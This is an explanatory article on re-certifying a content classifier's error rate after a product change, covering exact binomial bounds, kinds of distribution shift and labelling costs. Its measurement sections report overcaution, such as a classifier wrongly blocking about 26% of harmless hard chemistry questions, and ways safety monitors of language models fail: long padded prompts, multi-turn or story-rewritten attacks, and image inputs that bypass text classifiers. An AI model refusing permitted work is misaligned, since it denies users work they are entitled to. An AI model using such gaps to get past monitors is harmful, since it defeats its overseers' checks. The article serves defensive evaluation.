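# Re-certifying a content classifier's error rate after a product change

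## What an error-rate guarantee says and how a product change breaks it

A content classifier is a program that decides whether to block a message. Companies that run AI assistants use classifiers to stop requests for weapon instructions or malware, and social networks use them to catch abusive posts. All classifiers make mistakes, so a developer who wants customers or regulators to trust one may promise a limit on its mistakes, for example that it blocks at most 1% of harmless messages. If the developer supports this promise with a labelled sample and attaches a confidence level, the promise becomes a certificate, which is a statement that a specific error rate on a specific population of inputs is at most a stated limit, with a stated confidence.

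The guarantee covers only the named population, and a product change can alter the inputs the classifier receives. If the developer adds file uploads, opens the service in another language or sells it to schools, people begin to send different messages. The certificate may then be false even if the classifier is unchanged, because the certificate concerned the old population (the inputs that reached the classifier before the change) and the classifier now receives the new population (the inputs that reach it afterwards). Re-certification means establishing a limit on the error rate that holds for the new population.

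### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The classifier gives each input a score, which is higher the more harmful the input looks. The developer picks a threshold, and the system blocks every input that scores above it. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless inputs but lets more harmful ones through.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier blocks. The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through. Precision is the share of blocked inputs that are harmful. A classifier can be excellent on one of these measures and mediocre on another. For example, if a classifier with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.57% screens a million messages, 10,000 of them harmful, it blocks 9,000 harmful messages and 5,643 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore about 61%, even though it blocks only about one in 175 harmless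 messages.

Precision also changes when the share of harmful inputs changes. So do accuracy and the F1 score, which *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) counts among the widely used metrics with this weakness. A certificate therefore has to name its error measure exactly. For example, in *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) certify the share of errors among the cases on which a system acts. For an automatic blocker, that share is one minus precision, and a limit on it does not guarantee the same limit on the false positive rate.

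### The parts of a certificate

Suppose a developer draws 20,000 harmless messages from the old population, and human raters confirm that each one is harmless. The classifier blocks 114 of them, or 0.57%. The developer uses this count to issue a certificate with six parts.

| Part | In the example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Error measure | False positive rate | Which mistakes count, and out of what total |
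| Population | Messages sent to the assistant before file uploads | Whose messages the limit covers |
| Alpha | 1% | The limit on the error rate |
| Delta | 5% | The allowed probability that the certificate is wrong |
| Threshold | 0.80 | The score above which the system blocks |
| Classifier version | Version 3.1, with its text-processing steps | Which program produced the scores |

Delta, here 5%, is the part that people most often misread. It is the chance of drawing a sample so favorable that the computed upper limit falls below the true false positive rate. The other 95% is how often the procedure gives a correct limit. It is not the probability that this classifier's true rate is below 1%, because that rate is a fixed number that either is below 1% or is not. Clopper and Pearson gave the original statement in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934), which says that over repeated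 random samples, limits computed in this way are correct in a specified percentage of cases.

The 20,000 messages are a calibration sample, a set of labelled inputs that the developer uses to bound an error rate or set a threshold. They must not have been used in training, because the model would then look better than it is. The developer must also settle the classifier and the threshold before looking at the sample. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) describes this as a game in which a learner commits to a classifier, a verifier then draws the examples, and both evaluate the bound. A developer who instead tries many thresholds on the same 20,000 messages and reports the best result may have picked one that did well by chance. A valid way to search is the method of Priye and colleagues, which tests candidate thresholds in an order fixed beforehand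 and stops at the first failure, keeping the overall error probability within delta.

### The exact binomial bound

The developer can calculate a limit on the true error rate from the 114 mistakes in 20,000 using the standard tool, the one-sided version of Clopper and Pearson's limits.

1. Call the unknown false positive rate p. If the developer picks a harmless message at random from the population, the classifier blocks it with probability p.
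2. If the developer picks n messages independently, the number of blocked messages, K, behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The probability of k or fewer blocks is P(K ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where the sum runs over i = 0, 1, …, k and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i messages out of n.
3. This probability falls steadily as p rises. A high error rate makes a low count unlikely.
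4. Take the count k that the developer actually observed, and raise p until the probability of k or fewer blocks has dropped to exactly delta. That value of p is the upper bound, U. (If the classifier blocked all n messages, U is 1.)

U falls below the true error rate with probability at most delta. When it does, the observed count is so low that, at the true rate, a count that low or lower has probability below delta. The counts with this property run from zero up to some cutoff, and their total probability is the chance of a count at or below that cutoff, which is also below delta. The chance of drawing a sample that misleads the developer in this way is therefore less than 5%. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside, so it applies equally well to a large neural network and a list of forbidden words.

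With n = 20,000, k = 114 and delta = 5%, U is about 0.67%, so the developer can certify the 1% limit. The developer can also check whether the classifier passes without computing U. Priye and colleagues prove that U is at most alpha exactly when a true rate of alpha would give k or fewer mistakes with probability at most delta. At a true rate of 1%, the expected number of false positives is 200, and the chance of seeing 114 or fewer is below one in a billion. The classifier would still have passed with up to 176 false positives.

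Langford shows that when a sample contains no mistakes, the bound is at most ln(1/delta)/n, or roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. A sample of 300 harmless messages with no false positives is therefore enough to support a 1% limit.

Many people use a bell-curve approximation instead, which does little harm when counts are large but can pass a classifier that should fail when they are small. With one false positive in 300 messages, the observed rate plus 1.645 standard errors gives an upper limit of 0.88%, which looks like a pass, but the exact bound is about 1.57%. With no mistakes, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if 300 messages could show that the error rate is exactly zero. The exact method never has less than its stated confidence, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulatory authorities require exact intervals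 for this reason. Because counts are whole numbers, the exact method's real failure probability is usually a little below delta, which makes the bound slightly higher than it needs to be.

#### Two kinds of guarantee

A certificate with a delta is a high-confidence guarantee. It holds for the one deployed threshold, except with probability delta over the calibration sample. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a model's scores into predictions with a controlled error rate, usually offers a weaker guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the basic version, in which the guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over the calibration samples that the developer might have drawn.

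In the example, the developer would apply the conformal recipe with alpha at 1% by sorting the 20,000 harmless scores and putting the threshold at the 19,801st from the bottom, leaving 199 scores above it. Averaged over all possible samples, the classifier would then block a new harmless message with probability at most 1%. But in nearly half of those samples, the true rate would be above 1%. For 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%, the developer would use the exact bound, which allows only 176 false positives, 23 fewer than the conformal rule.

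#### Why the draws must be independent and from the right population

Step 2 relies on the sampled items being drawn independently. If one customer pastes the same newsletter into the assistant fifty times and all fifty copies end up in the sample, the classifier blocks all of them or none. The fifty copies then carry about as much information as one, and the count K varies more than the binomial formula allows, so U is too low too often. Langford calls independent drawing from the population the only unverifiable assumption in his framework and asks users to judge it case by case. In his example of weather forecasting, days are never quite independent, but well-separated days come close enough.

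The population is set at step 1, but it is easy to overlook because the formula uses only n, k and delta, not where the messages came from. Yet p is the error rate on the population the developer sampled, and U bounds only that p. Priye and colleagues state that all their formal guarantees apply only to the certification distribution. Conformal methods have a slightly looser version of the same restriction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the data, including the new message, leaves its probabilities unchanged. Messages from before and after a product change generally fail this condition, because a message's date then helps to predict what it looks like.

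### What file uploads do to the example

The 0.57% is an average over two groups. Of the 20,000 messages, 98% (19,600) are short chats, and the classifier blocks 98 of them, a rate of 0.5%. The other 2% (400) are long documents that users pasted into the chat, and it blocks 16 of those, a rate of 4%. This example treats these as the true rates for each group. The figures are invented, and a real classifier's rates would have to be measured, but a gap like this is plausible because a long document is more likely to contain an alarming phrase.

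Now the developer launches file uploads, and the long share of harmless messages rises from 2% to 20%. The new false positive rate is

0.80 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 4% = 1.2%.

The unchanged classifier treats each short chat and each long document as it did before, but it now blocks 12,000 of every million harmless messages instead of 5,700. That is 1.2%, which exceeds the certified limit of 1%.

The overall error rate is 0.5% plus 3.5% times the share of harmless messages that are long documents. It crosses 1% when that share reaches one seventh, or about 14%. It crosses the bound of 0.67% much sooner, at a share of just under 5%. The margin between 0.57% and 0.67% allows only for sampling error, not for a change in what people send.

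More labels from the old population would, in a way, make matters worse. With 200,000 old messages and the same observed rate, the upper bound tightens to about 0.60%, which is further from the true rate than 0.67% was. Delta doesn't account for this error, because its 5% is a probability over samples from the old population. On the new population, a 1% limit is wrong whichever sample the developer drew. The developer also gets no automatic warning, because messages that arrive after launch have no labels. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the same difficulty in hospitals, where a diagnostic model is used on real patients without the confirmed diagnoses that would reveal its mistakes.

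### Four kinds of shift

File uploads are one way to break a certificate, and other product changes break it differently. To sort them, write X for an input and Y for its correct label, harmful or harmless. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of input and label, and there are two equivalent ways to factor it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y).

P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y | X) is the chance that a given input is harmful. P(Y) is the share of inputs that are harmful, and P(X | Y) describes what harmful and harmless inputs each look like. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies shifts by which of these four quantities change.

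#### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. When a product adds file uploads, for example, the classifier receives more documents, but a given document is as harmful as before. González and colleagues cite a real case, Twitter's 2017 decision to raise its length limit from 140 to 280 characters. A model that tracked opinion about a politician would then receive longer tweets, but the extra length didn't make any tweet more positive or negative.

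The false positive rate is an average over harmless inputs, so it rises when the mix of those inputs shifts towards kinds the classifier wrongly flags more often. The rate can also fall. It would have dropped to 0.5% if the share of long inputs had fallen to zero.

#### Label shift

Under label shift, the share of harmful inputs, P(Y), changes, but what harmful and harmless inputs look like does not. For example, the developer might stop asking for a phone number at sign-up, which lets banned users return. Harmful messages might then rise from 1% to 5% of traffic, but they are the same kinds of harmful messages as before, and ordinary users' messages don't change.

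The certificate remains valid under this kind of shift. The false positive rate depends only on how harmless messages look to the classifier, and the false negative rate only on how harmful ones look, and neither has changed. González and colleagues rely on this when they apply a classifier's true and false positive rates from old data to new data. They add that an unchanged P(X | Y) is hard to verify in practice. This matters here because returning abusers may have learned new tricks, which can raise the false negative rate while the false positive rate stays the same.

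It therefore matters which of the two has happened, but this may not be clear from the numbers. A jump in the share of blocked messages could mean more abuse, which leaves the certificate valid, or more long documents, which may invalidate it. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. González and colleagues construct a case that meets both definitions, in which harmful and harmless inputs occupy separate ranges that never touch and only the proportions between them change.

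The developer has to choose between covariate shift and label shift by reasoning about how the labels arise, and more log data can't replace that reasoning. Castro and colleagues offer a test for medical scans: if editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation, then the image causes the annotation. Similarly, when raters read a message and apply a written policy to it, the text determines the label, so a change in the mix of messages is naturally modeled as covariate shift. When the label records a fact outside the text, such as whether the sender's account belonged to a fraud ring, label shift is the more natural model.

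#### Conditional shift

Under conditional shift, the correct label for the same input changes, usually because the content policy has been rewritten. Suppose the old policy treats questions about lock-picking as harmful and the new one permits them. Users send the same messages and the classifier gives them the same scores, but each blocked lock-picking question is now a false positive instead of a correct block. If such questions make up 0.6% of the messages that are harmless under the new policy, and the classifier blocks them all, the false positive rate in the example rises from 0.57% to about 1.17%. This increase is nearly as large as the one caused by file uploads.

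Label shift also changes P(Y | X), because an ambiguous message is more likely to have come from an abuser if abusers become more common. Unlike conditional shift, though, label shift doesn't change the policy's rule, so each message still gets the same label.

Researchers widely agree that this is the worst case. González and colleagues call it the hardest type of shift for any model that learns from examples, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the labels mean. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also ranks it as the most difficult. Castro and colleagues see relabelling, at least in part, as the likely remedy, though they call it tedious. The terminology varies between papers. González and colleagues call this "concept shift", while Castro and colleagues call it "annotation shift" and use "conditional shift" for a change in P(X | Y), such as a disease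 that begins to look different on a scan.

#### Loss of overlap

Overlap means that every kind of input in the new population also occurred in the old one. Launching the product in Thai violates overlap if the old population contained no Thai. The old sample then provides no evidence about how often the classifier blocks harmless Thai messages. If Thai makes up 10% of the new harmless messages and the rest look as before, the overall false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.5%, if the classifier blocks none of the harmless Thai messages, to about 10.5%, if it blocks all of them.

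Loss of overlap can occur even when P(Y | X) is stable, so it is best treated as an extreme case of covariate shift. When long documents became more common, the developer had 400 old ones to learn from, but there are no old Thai documents. Calculating an importance weight (how many times more common an input is in the new population than in the old) would therefore require dividing by zero. Castro and colleagues make the general point in terms of training, saying that there is no guarantee about kinds of variation that the old data lack.

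File uploads could easily cause this problem too. Before the change, long documents were texts that people pasted into a chat window. If users now upload spreadsheets and scanned contracts, the 4% rate for pasted text may not apply to them, and a developer who puts them all in one "long" category will not notice.

### Changes to the measuring pipeline

All of this assumes that the classifier gives the same message the same score before and after the change, which is often untrue. The user's message goes through several processing steps before it is scored, and engineers change those steps for reasons unrelated to safety.

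Truncation is a common product change that can break the guarantee. Suppose the system starts to pass only the first 2,000 words of each file to the classifier, to save time. A harmless report with an alarming passage on its tenth page may now score low instead of high, but so may a harmful file with its instructions at the end. The false positive rate can fall while the false negative rate rises, even though the users, files and policy haven't changed. A new tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a language model reads, can also raise or lower scores, and by different amounts in different languages, so that a threshold of 0.80 no longer separates messages in the same way.

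Castro and colleagues describe the medical counterpart as acquisition shift. When a hospital replaces its scanner, the images change although the patients' anatomy has not. The paper separates the physical reality from the image that records it, and it is useful to separate a message from the processed text that the classifier receives in the same way. A developer who monitors only the messages will miss a shift in the processed text.

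The version named in a certificate therefore has to include the processing steps along with the model's weights. If the developer kept the original messages and the raters judged them in full, the old labels remain correct after a pipeline change, and the developer can run the same messages through the new pipeline and count the mistakes again. The developer can't do this if it kept only the old scores.

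## How far classifiers degrade when their inputs change

The error rates in the file-upload example were invented. Researchers measured real ones in 2025 and 2026, and some changed far more than the example's rise from 0.57% to 1.2%. The most informative tests for re-certification keep the classifier and its threshold fixed and change only the inputs, as happens when a product gains a new feature. Google DeepMind ran tests close to this design on classifiers for its language model Gemini.

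### Long inputs to Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of these are activation probes, small models that compute a score from the numbers a language model produces internally while processing a prompt. Gemini computes those numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation compared with running a second language model on every message.

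The team trained nearly all its probes without long prompts. It set each probe's threshold on a separate collection of short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. It then ran the probes on very long prompts with the same thresholds. The team made the harmless long prompts by adding the contents of public code repositories to coding requests from the short test set. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The long attacks contain a harmful request surrounded by the same kind of padding.

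| Classifier | False positives, short | False positives, long | False negatives, short | False negatives, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention probe with long training prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
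| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as classifier | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the result. It caught about 86% of the short attacks but less than 1% of the long ones. The MultiMax probe keeps only the highest-scoring tokens. It caught every long attack but also blocked 82% of the long harmless prompts, probably because a prompt that long nearly always contains some harmless token with a high score.

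The linear probe stopped detecting attacks but would still have met a certificate that covered only false positives. The MultiMax probe blocked most of its harmless users, yet a certificate that covered only false negatives would still have held.

The comparison is better controlled for false positives than for false negatives, because the long harmless prompts reuse requests from the short test set, while the long attacks come from a separate set of harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues also give two different counts for the long attacks, 1,718 and 436, so it is hard to judge how precise the false-negative rates for them are. Neither problem could plausibly explain a jump from 10% to 88%.

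The team responded mainly by redesigning the probe. The version it selected slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes a weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest. It missed only 3% of the long attacks, even though it was trained without long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The team also tried a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash handles the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. The cascade made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars are wide. Google used these findings when it put probes into its public Gemini products.

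Even the selected probe would need a new certificate under a 1% limit on false positives. Its false positive rate of 0.7% on about 33,000 short prompts passes easily. On the long prompts, its rate of 1.23% corresponds to 10 false positives in 812, which gives an exact binomial upper bound of about 2.1%. With a sample of that size, the developer could certify the 1% limit only if the probe produced no more than three false positives.

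The redesign also helped less with other kinds of change. The selected probe missed 8.6% of the short, plain attacks, but 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories.

### Prompts from an unfamiliar source

Inputs of the usual length can still come from a source that was not in the classifier's training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The classifiers were again probes, this time on four open language models. In the usual test, a researcher sets aside some prompts from each dataset and trains on the rest, so the training data includes every source in the test. Fomin instead removed a whole dataset from training, tested on it, and repeated this for each dataset.

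Some of the datasets contain only harmless or only malicious prompts, so accuracy on them directly gives the false positive or false negative rate. For the probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the false positive rate on harmless emails from the energy company Enron rose from 0.8% in the usual test to 17.4% when the Enron data was removed from training. The false negative rate on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, rose from 0.5% to 20.6% when Mosscap was removed from training.

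These are among the larger gaps. Across the five harmless datasets, the false positive rate on an unseen source ranged from 0.4% to 17.4%, with an average of 6.8%, so the average would poorly predict the rate for any one of them. Results for one classifier also don't necessarily carry over to another. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, while a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them.

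Fomin traces part of the problem to the way researchers build benchmarks. If every Enron email in the training data is harmless, the classifier can learn that prompts resembling Enron emails are harmless instead of learning what an attack looks like. A second classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the training examples, failed to close the gap, and the best added 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

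This design resembles a product launch less than Google DeepMind's does, because the before and after rates come from two different classifiers, one trained with the dataset and one without it. Fomin also computed the two rates on different samples, 4,000 Enron emails in the usual test and 10,000 in the other. The results show how much a classifier gains from training on a source. They predict how much a launch will degrade a classifier only if the new traffic differs from the training data about as much as an omitted dataset does, and real traffic could differ more or less.

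#### Why a fall in AUC is not a rise in the error rate

Fomin's main result is that the Llama probe's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't determine how many harmless scores lie above a given threshold, which is what a certificate depends on.

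A developer can't calculate a new false positive rate from a fall of 8.4 points in AUC. Suppose file uploads added 0.1 to the score of every message, harmful or harmless. The messages would stay in the same order, so the AUC wouldn't change, but every harmless message that used to score between 0.70 and 0.80 would now exceed the threshold of 0.80. If harmful messages instead scored lower and harmless ones didn't change, the AUC would fall but the false positive rate would stay the same.

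Fomin's best threshold for an individual held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so no single threshold suited them all.

### A new policy and new kinds of abuse

A developer can also change the rules. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, studied three ready-made safety classifiers under a policy with an added rule that an assistant must not agree to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver had been trained only on rules about harmful content. On one dataset, they caught violations of the added rule about 12 percentage points less often than violations of the rules they were trained on. WildGuard, whose training had covered the added rule, caught 91% of the violations. How much a policy change degrades a classifier therefore depends on what its training covered, which a developer who bought it from someone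 else may not know.

In the same study, Sandoval and Topcu added ten categories of abuse, one at a time, to traffic that Llama-Guard-3 was screening. The classifier missed between 10.5% and 40.9% of the abuse, depending on the category, and its false positive rate ranged from 0% to 7.0%. Because it was much weaker on some kinds of abuse than on others, its overall false negative rate can rise steeply when abusers switch from one kind to another, just as the false positive rate rose when long documents became more common. These figures don't measure degradation, because there are no matching figures from before a change. The researchers had kept the ten categories out of the training data for a correction layer they were testing, not out of Llama-Guard-3's own training.

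Retraining a classifier to reduce one kind of error can increase another. Sandoval and Topcu retrained Llama-Guard-3 on 480 newly labelled items. The false negative rate fell from 23.8% to 17.5%, but the false positive rate rose from 4.7% to 7.5%. This retraining would have invalidated a developer's existing certificate on the false positive rate.

Errors in the labels complicate all such comparisons. An AI judge supplied the labels in this study, and it disagreed with human raters on 7% to 8% of items, which is large next to a limit of 1%. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a multilingual safety classifier, reports error rates before and after correcting for mislabelled items in an English benchmark. With no change to the classifier, the correction lowered the smaller model's false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%. If the new data are labelled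 less accurately than the old, some of the apparent degradation will come from labelling errors.

### Images and languages

The most complete failure came when the input changed from text to images. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text-only classifiers worked normally on text. They blocked harmful messages more often than ordinary harmless ones, by 87 and 80 percentage points. When the researchers sent the content as images, both classifiers blocked 0 of 100 harmful inputs and 0 of 200 harmless ones.

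The images never reached the classifiers, so they had nothing to classify. A third classifier that accepts images separated harmful from harmless inputs about equally well in both forms, so images were not inherently too hard to classify. A developer who added image uploads and checked only the false positive rate would see it at zero, which would look like an improvement. The certificate would still hold, even though the image channel had no protection.

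There is less evidence on new languages. Fomin included one dataset of multilingual jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its safety rules. The Llama probe missed 44.2% of them when it had not been trained on that dataset. There is no comparable figure for a probe that had been trained on it, and the prompts differ from the others in style as well as language. The 44.2% figure is therefore a reason for concern about a launch in Thai, but not an estimate of the miss rate there.

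### False positives on real users' messages

Benchmarks contain far more attacks and trick questions than ordinary traffic does, so the rates above are a poor guide to what a typical user would experience. The short harmless test set from Kramár and colleagues is closer to ordinary traffic. It includes real coding requests from a Google product, with personal information removed, while the training traffic came from a different Google product. The selected probe's 0.7% is therefore a false positive rate that a developer has published for data drawn at least partly from production traffic. But the set also contains material that Google uses to train Gemini, and the test does not compare one product before and after a launch.

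Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concluded in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that its classifiers did not refuse a significant amount of user traffic. But the error rate for specialists can be much higher than the overall rate. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science benchmark. Larger versions of the classifier generally did better, which Anthropic says suggests that the smaller ones did not understand the chemistry well enough.

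A gap that wide means that a small new user group can invalidate a certificate. The false positive rate in the earlier example was 0.57%. If the product were then sold to research chemists whose harmless questions resemble GPQA's, and the classifier blocked 26% of them, those questions would need to make up only about 1.7% of harmless messages to push the overall rate above 1%.

Privacy is one reason so few studies observe a real launch. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) describes services whose contracts or privacy policies forbid staff, and sometimes other AI models, from reading what customers type. The Microsoft researchers therefore had to test their own proposal on 13 public datasets. Averaged over those datasets, three openly available classifiers blocked 6% to 10% of harmless inputs and missed 46% to 59% of harmful ones. A developer could not use these averages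 to certify a particular product, because its traffic will not resemble an even mixture of the 13 datasets. To measure the error rate on the new population directly, the developer needs permission to read and label at least a sample of the new messages.

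## Certifying again with freshly labelled data

The safest way to re-certify is to treat the changed product as a new one. The developer draws a random sample of the messages it now receives, has people label them, counts the classifier's mistakes and recomputes the exact binomial bound. The calculation uses no data from the old population, so the bound is valid even if the launch changed the mix of inputs, the share of harmful ones or the policy itself. The method requires only correct labels and independent random draws from the population the certificate covers, but the developer has to pay for the new labels.

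### Taking the sample from a staged rollout

Developers can't sample messages from a product that has no users yet, so many release a change to a small share of users first. They can then label those users' messages and launch to everyone only if the classifier passes. If developers pick the early users at random, those users' messages should resemble what everyone would send, at least at first.

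Early users are often volunteers, employees or customers in one country. Suppose that long documents make up 10% of harmless messages among the early users of file uploads, but 20% after the full launch. The false positive rate during the rollout is then 0.85%. A sample of 20,000 harmless messages from the rollout would contain about 170 false positives, within the 176 that a 1% limit allows. After the full launch, the rate is 1.2%, which is above the limit.

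Even a random sample can miss later patterns of use if it is taken early in a rollout. People need weeks to discover what a feature is good for, and abusers may not probe it until they hear about it. A rollout sample is therefore probably a better guide to false positives than to false negatives. As a precaution, the developer can certify short chats and long documents separately. If each group's error rate is at most 1%, the rate for any mixture of the two is also at most 1%. If long documents fail, the developer finds out before they become common.

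The developer should also fix the sample size in advance. Rerunning the test every evening and stopping at the first pass gives a bad classifier many chances to pass by luck, which raises the probability of a wrong certificate above delta.

### How many labels are enough

To certify an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the developer needs at least 299 freshly labelled messages if the classifier makes no mistakes on them. This is because a classifier with a 1% error rate would label all 299 correctly with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. If the classifier makes one mistake, the developer needs 473 messages, and if it makes three, 773.

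Planning for 299 messages makes sense only if the classifier is almost perfect. A classifier with a true false positive rate of 0.5% is well within the limit, but has only a 22% chance of classifying 299 harmless messages without a mistake. Priye and colleagues call the chance of obtaining a certificate its availability. They compute it exactly as the probability that a binomial count with n draws and rate r is at most e*, where r is the true error rate and e* is the largest number of mistakes with which the test still passes.

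They work through a 10% limit with a 5% chance that any certificate is wrong. To certify several groups at once, they divide that 5% equally among them (the Bonferroni correction), so each of fifty groups must pass at 0.1%. These are the sample sizes that give each group an 80% chance of passing:

| Groups | True error rate | Labelled cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
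| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Going from one group to fifty multiplies the sample per group by 2.5. Moving the true error rate from 5% to 9%, still below the limit, multiplies it by 30. A rough formula shows why:

n ≈ [(z₁ · √(alpha(1 − alpha)) + z₂ · √(r(1 − r))) / (alpha − r)]².

Here z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing, and z₁ depends on the required confidence. The number of groups affects only z₁, which rises slowly from 1.645 for one group to 3.09 for fifty. The margin between the limit and the true rate is in the denominator, and the whole expression is squared, so a margin one fifth as wide needs at least 25 times as many labels.

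For the 1% limit in the running example, certification requires about 1,900 harmless messages if the true rate is 0.5%, about 14,000 if it is 0.8%, and nearly 60,000 if it is 0.9%. When the true rate is close to the limit, improving the classifier or raising the threshold is often better than buying more labels.

Reporting on many groups still requires a lot of labelling. Fifty groups at 450 labels each need 22,500 labels in total, compared with 179 for one group. Priye and colleagues found that splitting delta unequally helps somewhat. If the developer fixes the split beforehand and gives more of delta to groups that are close to passing, more of the traffic gets a certificate and the total error probability stays within delta. The average gain was 3.8 percentage points of traffic when they knew the true error rates, and 1.1 points when they had to estimate them.

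### Why false negatives cost more

The sample sizes above count only harmless messages for false positives and only harmful messages for false negatives. Nearly all messages are harmless, so false negatives require far more labelling. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, the developer has to label about 300,000 random messages to find 300 harmful ones. Even then, the developer can certify a 1% limit on missed harmful messages only if the classifier missed none of those 300. A 10% limit is more realistic. Certifying that limit for a classifier that truly misses 5% takes 179 harmful messages, or about 179,000 labels.

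Certifying the false positive rate can take even less labelling than the sample sizes suggest, because the logs already record how many messages the classifier blocked. Suppose it blocked 6,600 of a million. Even if all of those were harmless and 30% of all messages were harmful, the false positive rate in that traffic would be at most 6,600 in 700,000, or 0.94%. There is no comparable shortcut for false negatives, because the missed messages are among the 993,400 that the classifier let through.

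In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) examine the labelling this requires of social networks, which must report the accuracy of their automated moderation under EU law. They calculate that estimating a 0.1% share of harmful content to within a fifth of its value takes 95,941 random labels, and getting within a tenth takes 383,762. They also show that accuracy alone can be very misleading. A keyword filter they built for news-site comments was about 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic ones.

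### Sampling by score band

Wei and colleagues reduce the labelling needed by sampling more heavily where harm is likely. A model scores every message, the developer divides the messages into bands by score, and people label a random sample from each band. The bands have different sampling rates, so the developer must correct for them. If a band contains N messages and people label n of them, each labelled message counts N/n times. This is inverse-probability weighting, because n/N is the probability that a message was selected. The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the scoring model is poor, though a poor model makes it less precise.

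In an invented example, a classifier screens a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. It blocks every message scoring above 0.80, which gives it a false negative rate of 10%. The developer labels 2,000 messages from each band.

| Score band | Messages | Truly harmful | Messages that each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 (blocked) | 6,600 | 900 | 3.3 |
| 0.20 to 0.80 | 43,400 | 80 | 21.7 |
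| Below 0.20 | 950,000 | 20 | 475 |

The sample from the low band will probably contain no harmful messages, giving an apparently acceptable estimated false negative rate of about 8%. But finding none in 2,000 messages is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a harmful share of 0.15%, or about 1,420 messages in a band this large. The false negative rate could therefore be as high as 62%, even if the developer knew exactly how many harmful messages were in the other two bands. If the sample does contain one harmful message, it will count as 475 and raise the estimate to 38%.

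So the band with the least harm per message contributes most of the uncertainty. To show that it contains no more than 100 harmful messages, the developer needs to label about 28,500 messages from it and find none harmful. That would lower the upper limit on the false negative rate to about 17%, again ignoring the uncertainty in the other bands. This takes far fewer labels than 300,000 random ones, but it supports a much weaker claim.

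The best allocation gives each band labels in proportion to N · √(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of messages in the band and p is the share of them that are harmful. The formula would put 70% of the labels for unblocked messages in the low band, although that band contains only a fifth of the missed harm. The developer doesn't know p beforehand, so Wei and colleagues estimate it from a small pilot sample in each band. They add one imaginary harmful message and one imaginary harmless message to each sample. Otherwise, the formula would assign no further labels to a band whose pilot sample contained no harmful messages.

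Their method reduced the number of labels needed by up to half on the news-site comments. On six Reddit forums the reduction was between 15% and 42%, even though they had trained the scoring model on posts from a different forum. The harmful shares there ranged from 1.5% to 7%, so the reduction could be quite different at a harmful share of 0.1%. Their confidence intervals also use the bell-curve approximation, which breaks down in a band with no harmful messages. A developer who needs a strict certificate can divide delta among the bands, compute an exact bound in each, and then combine the worst cases.

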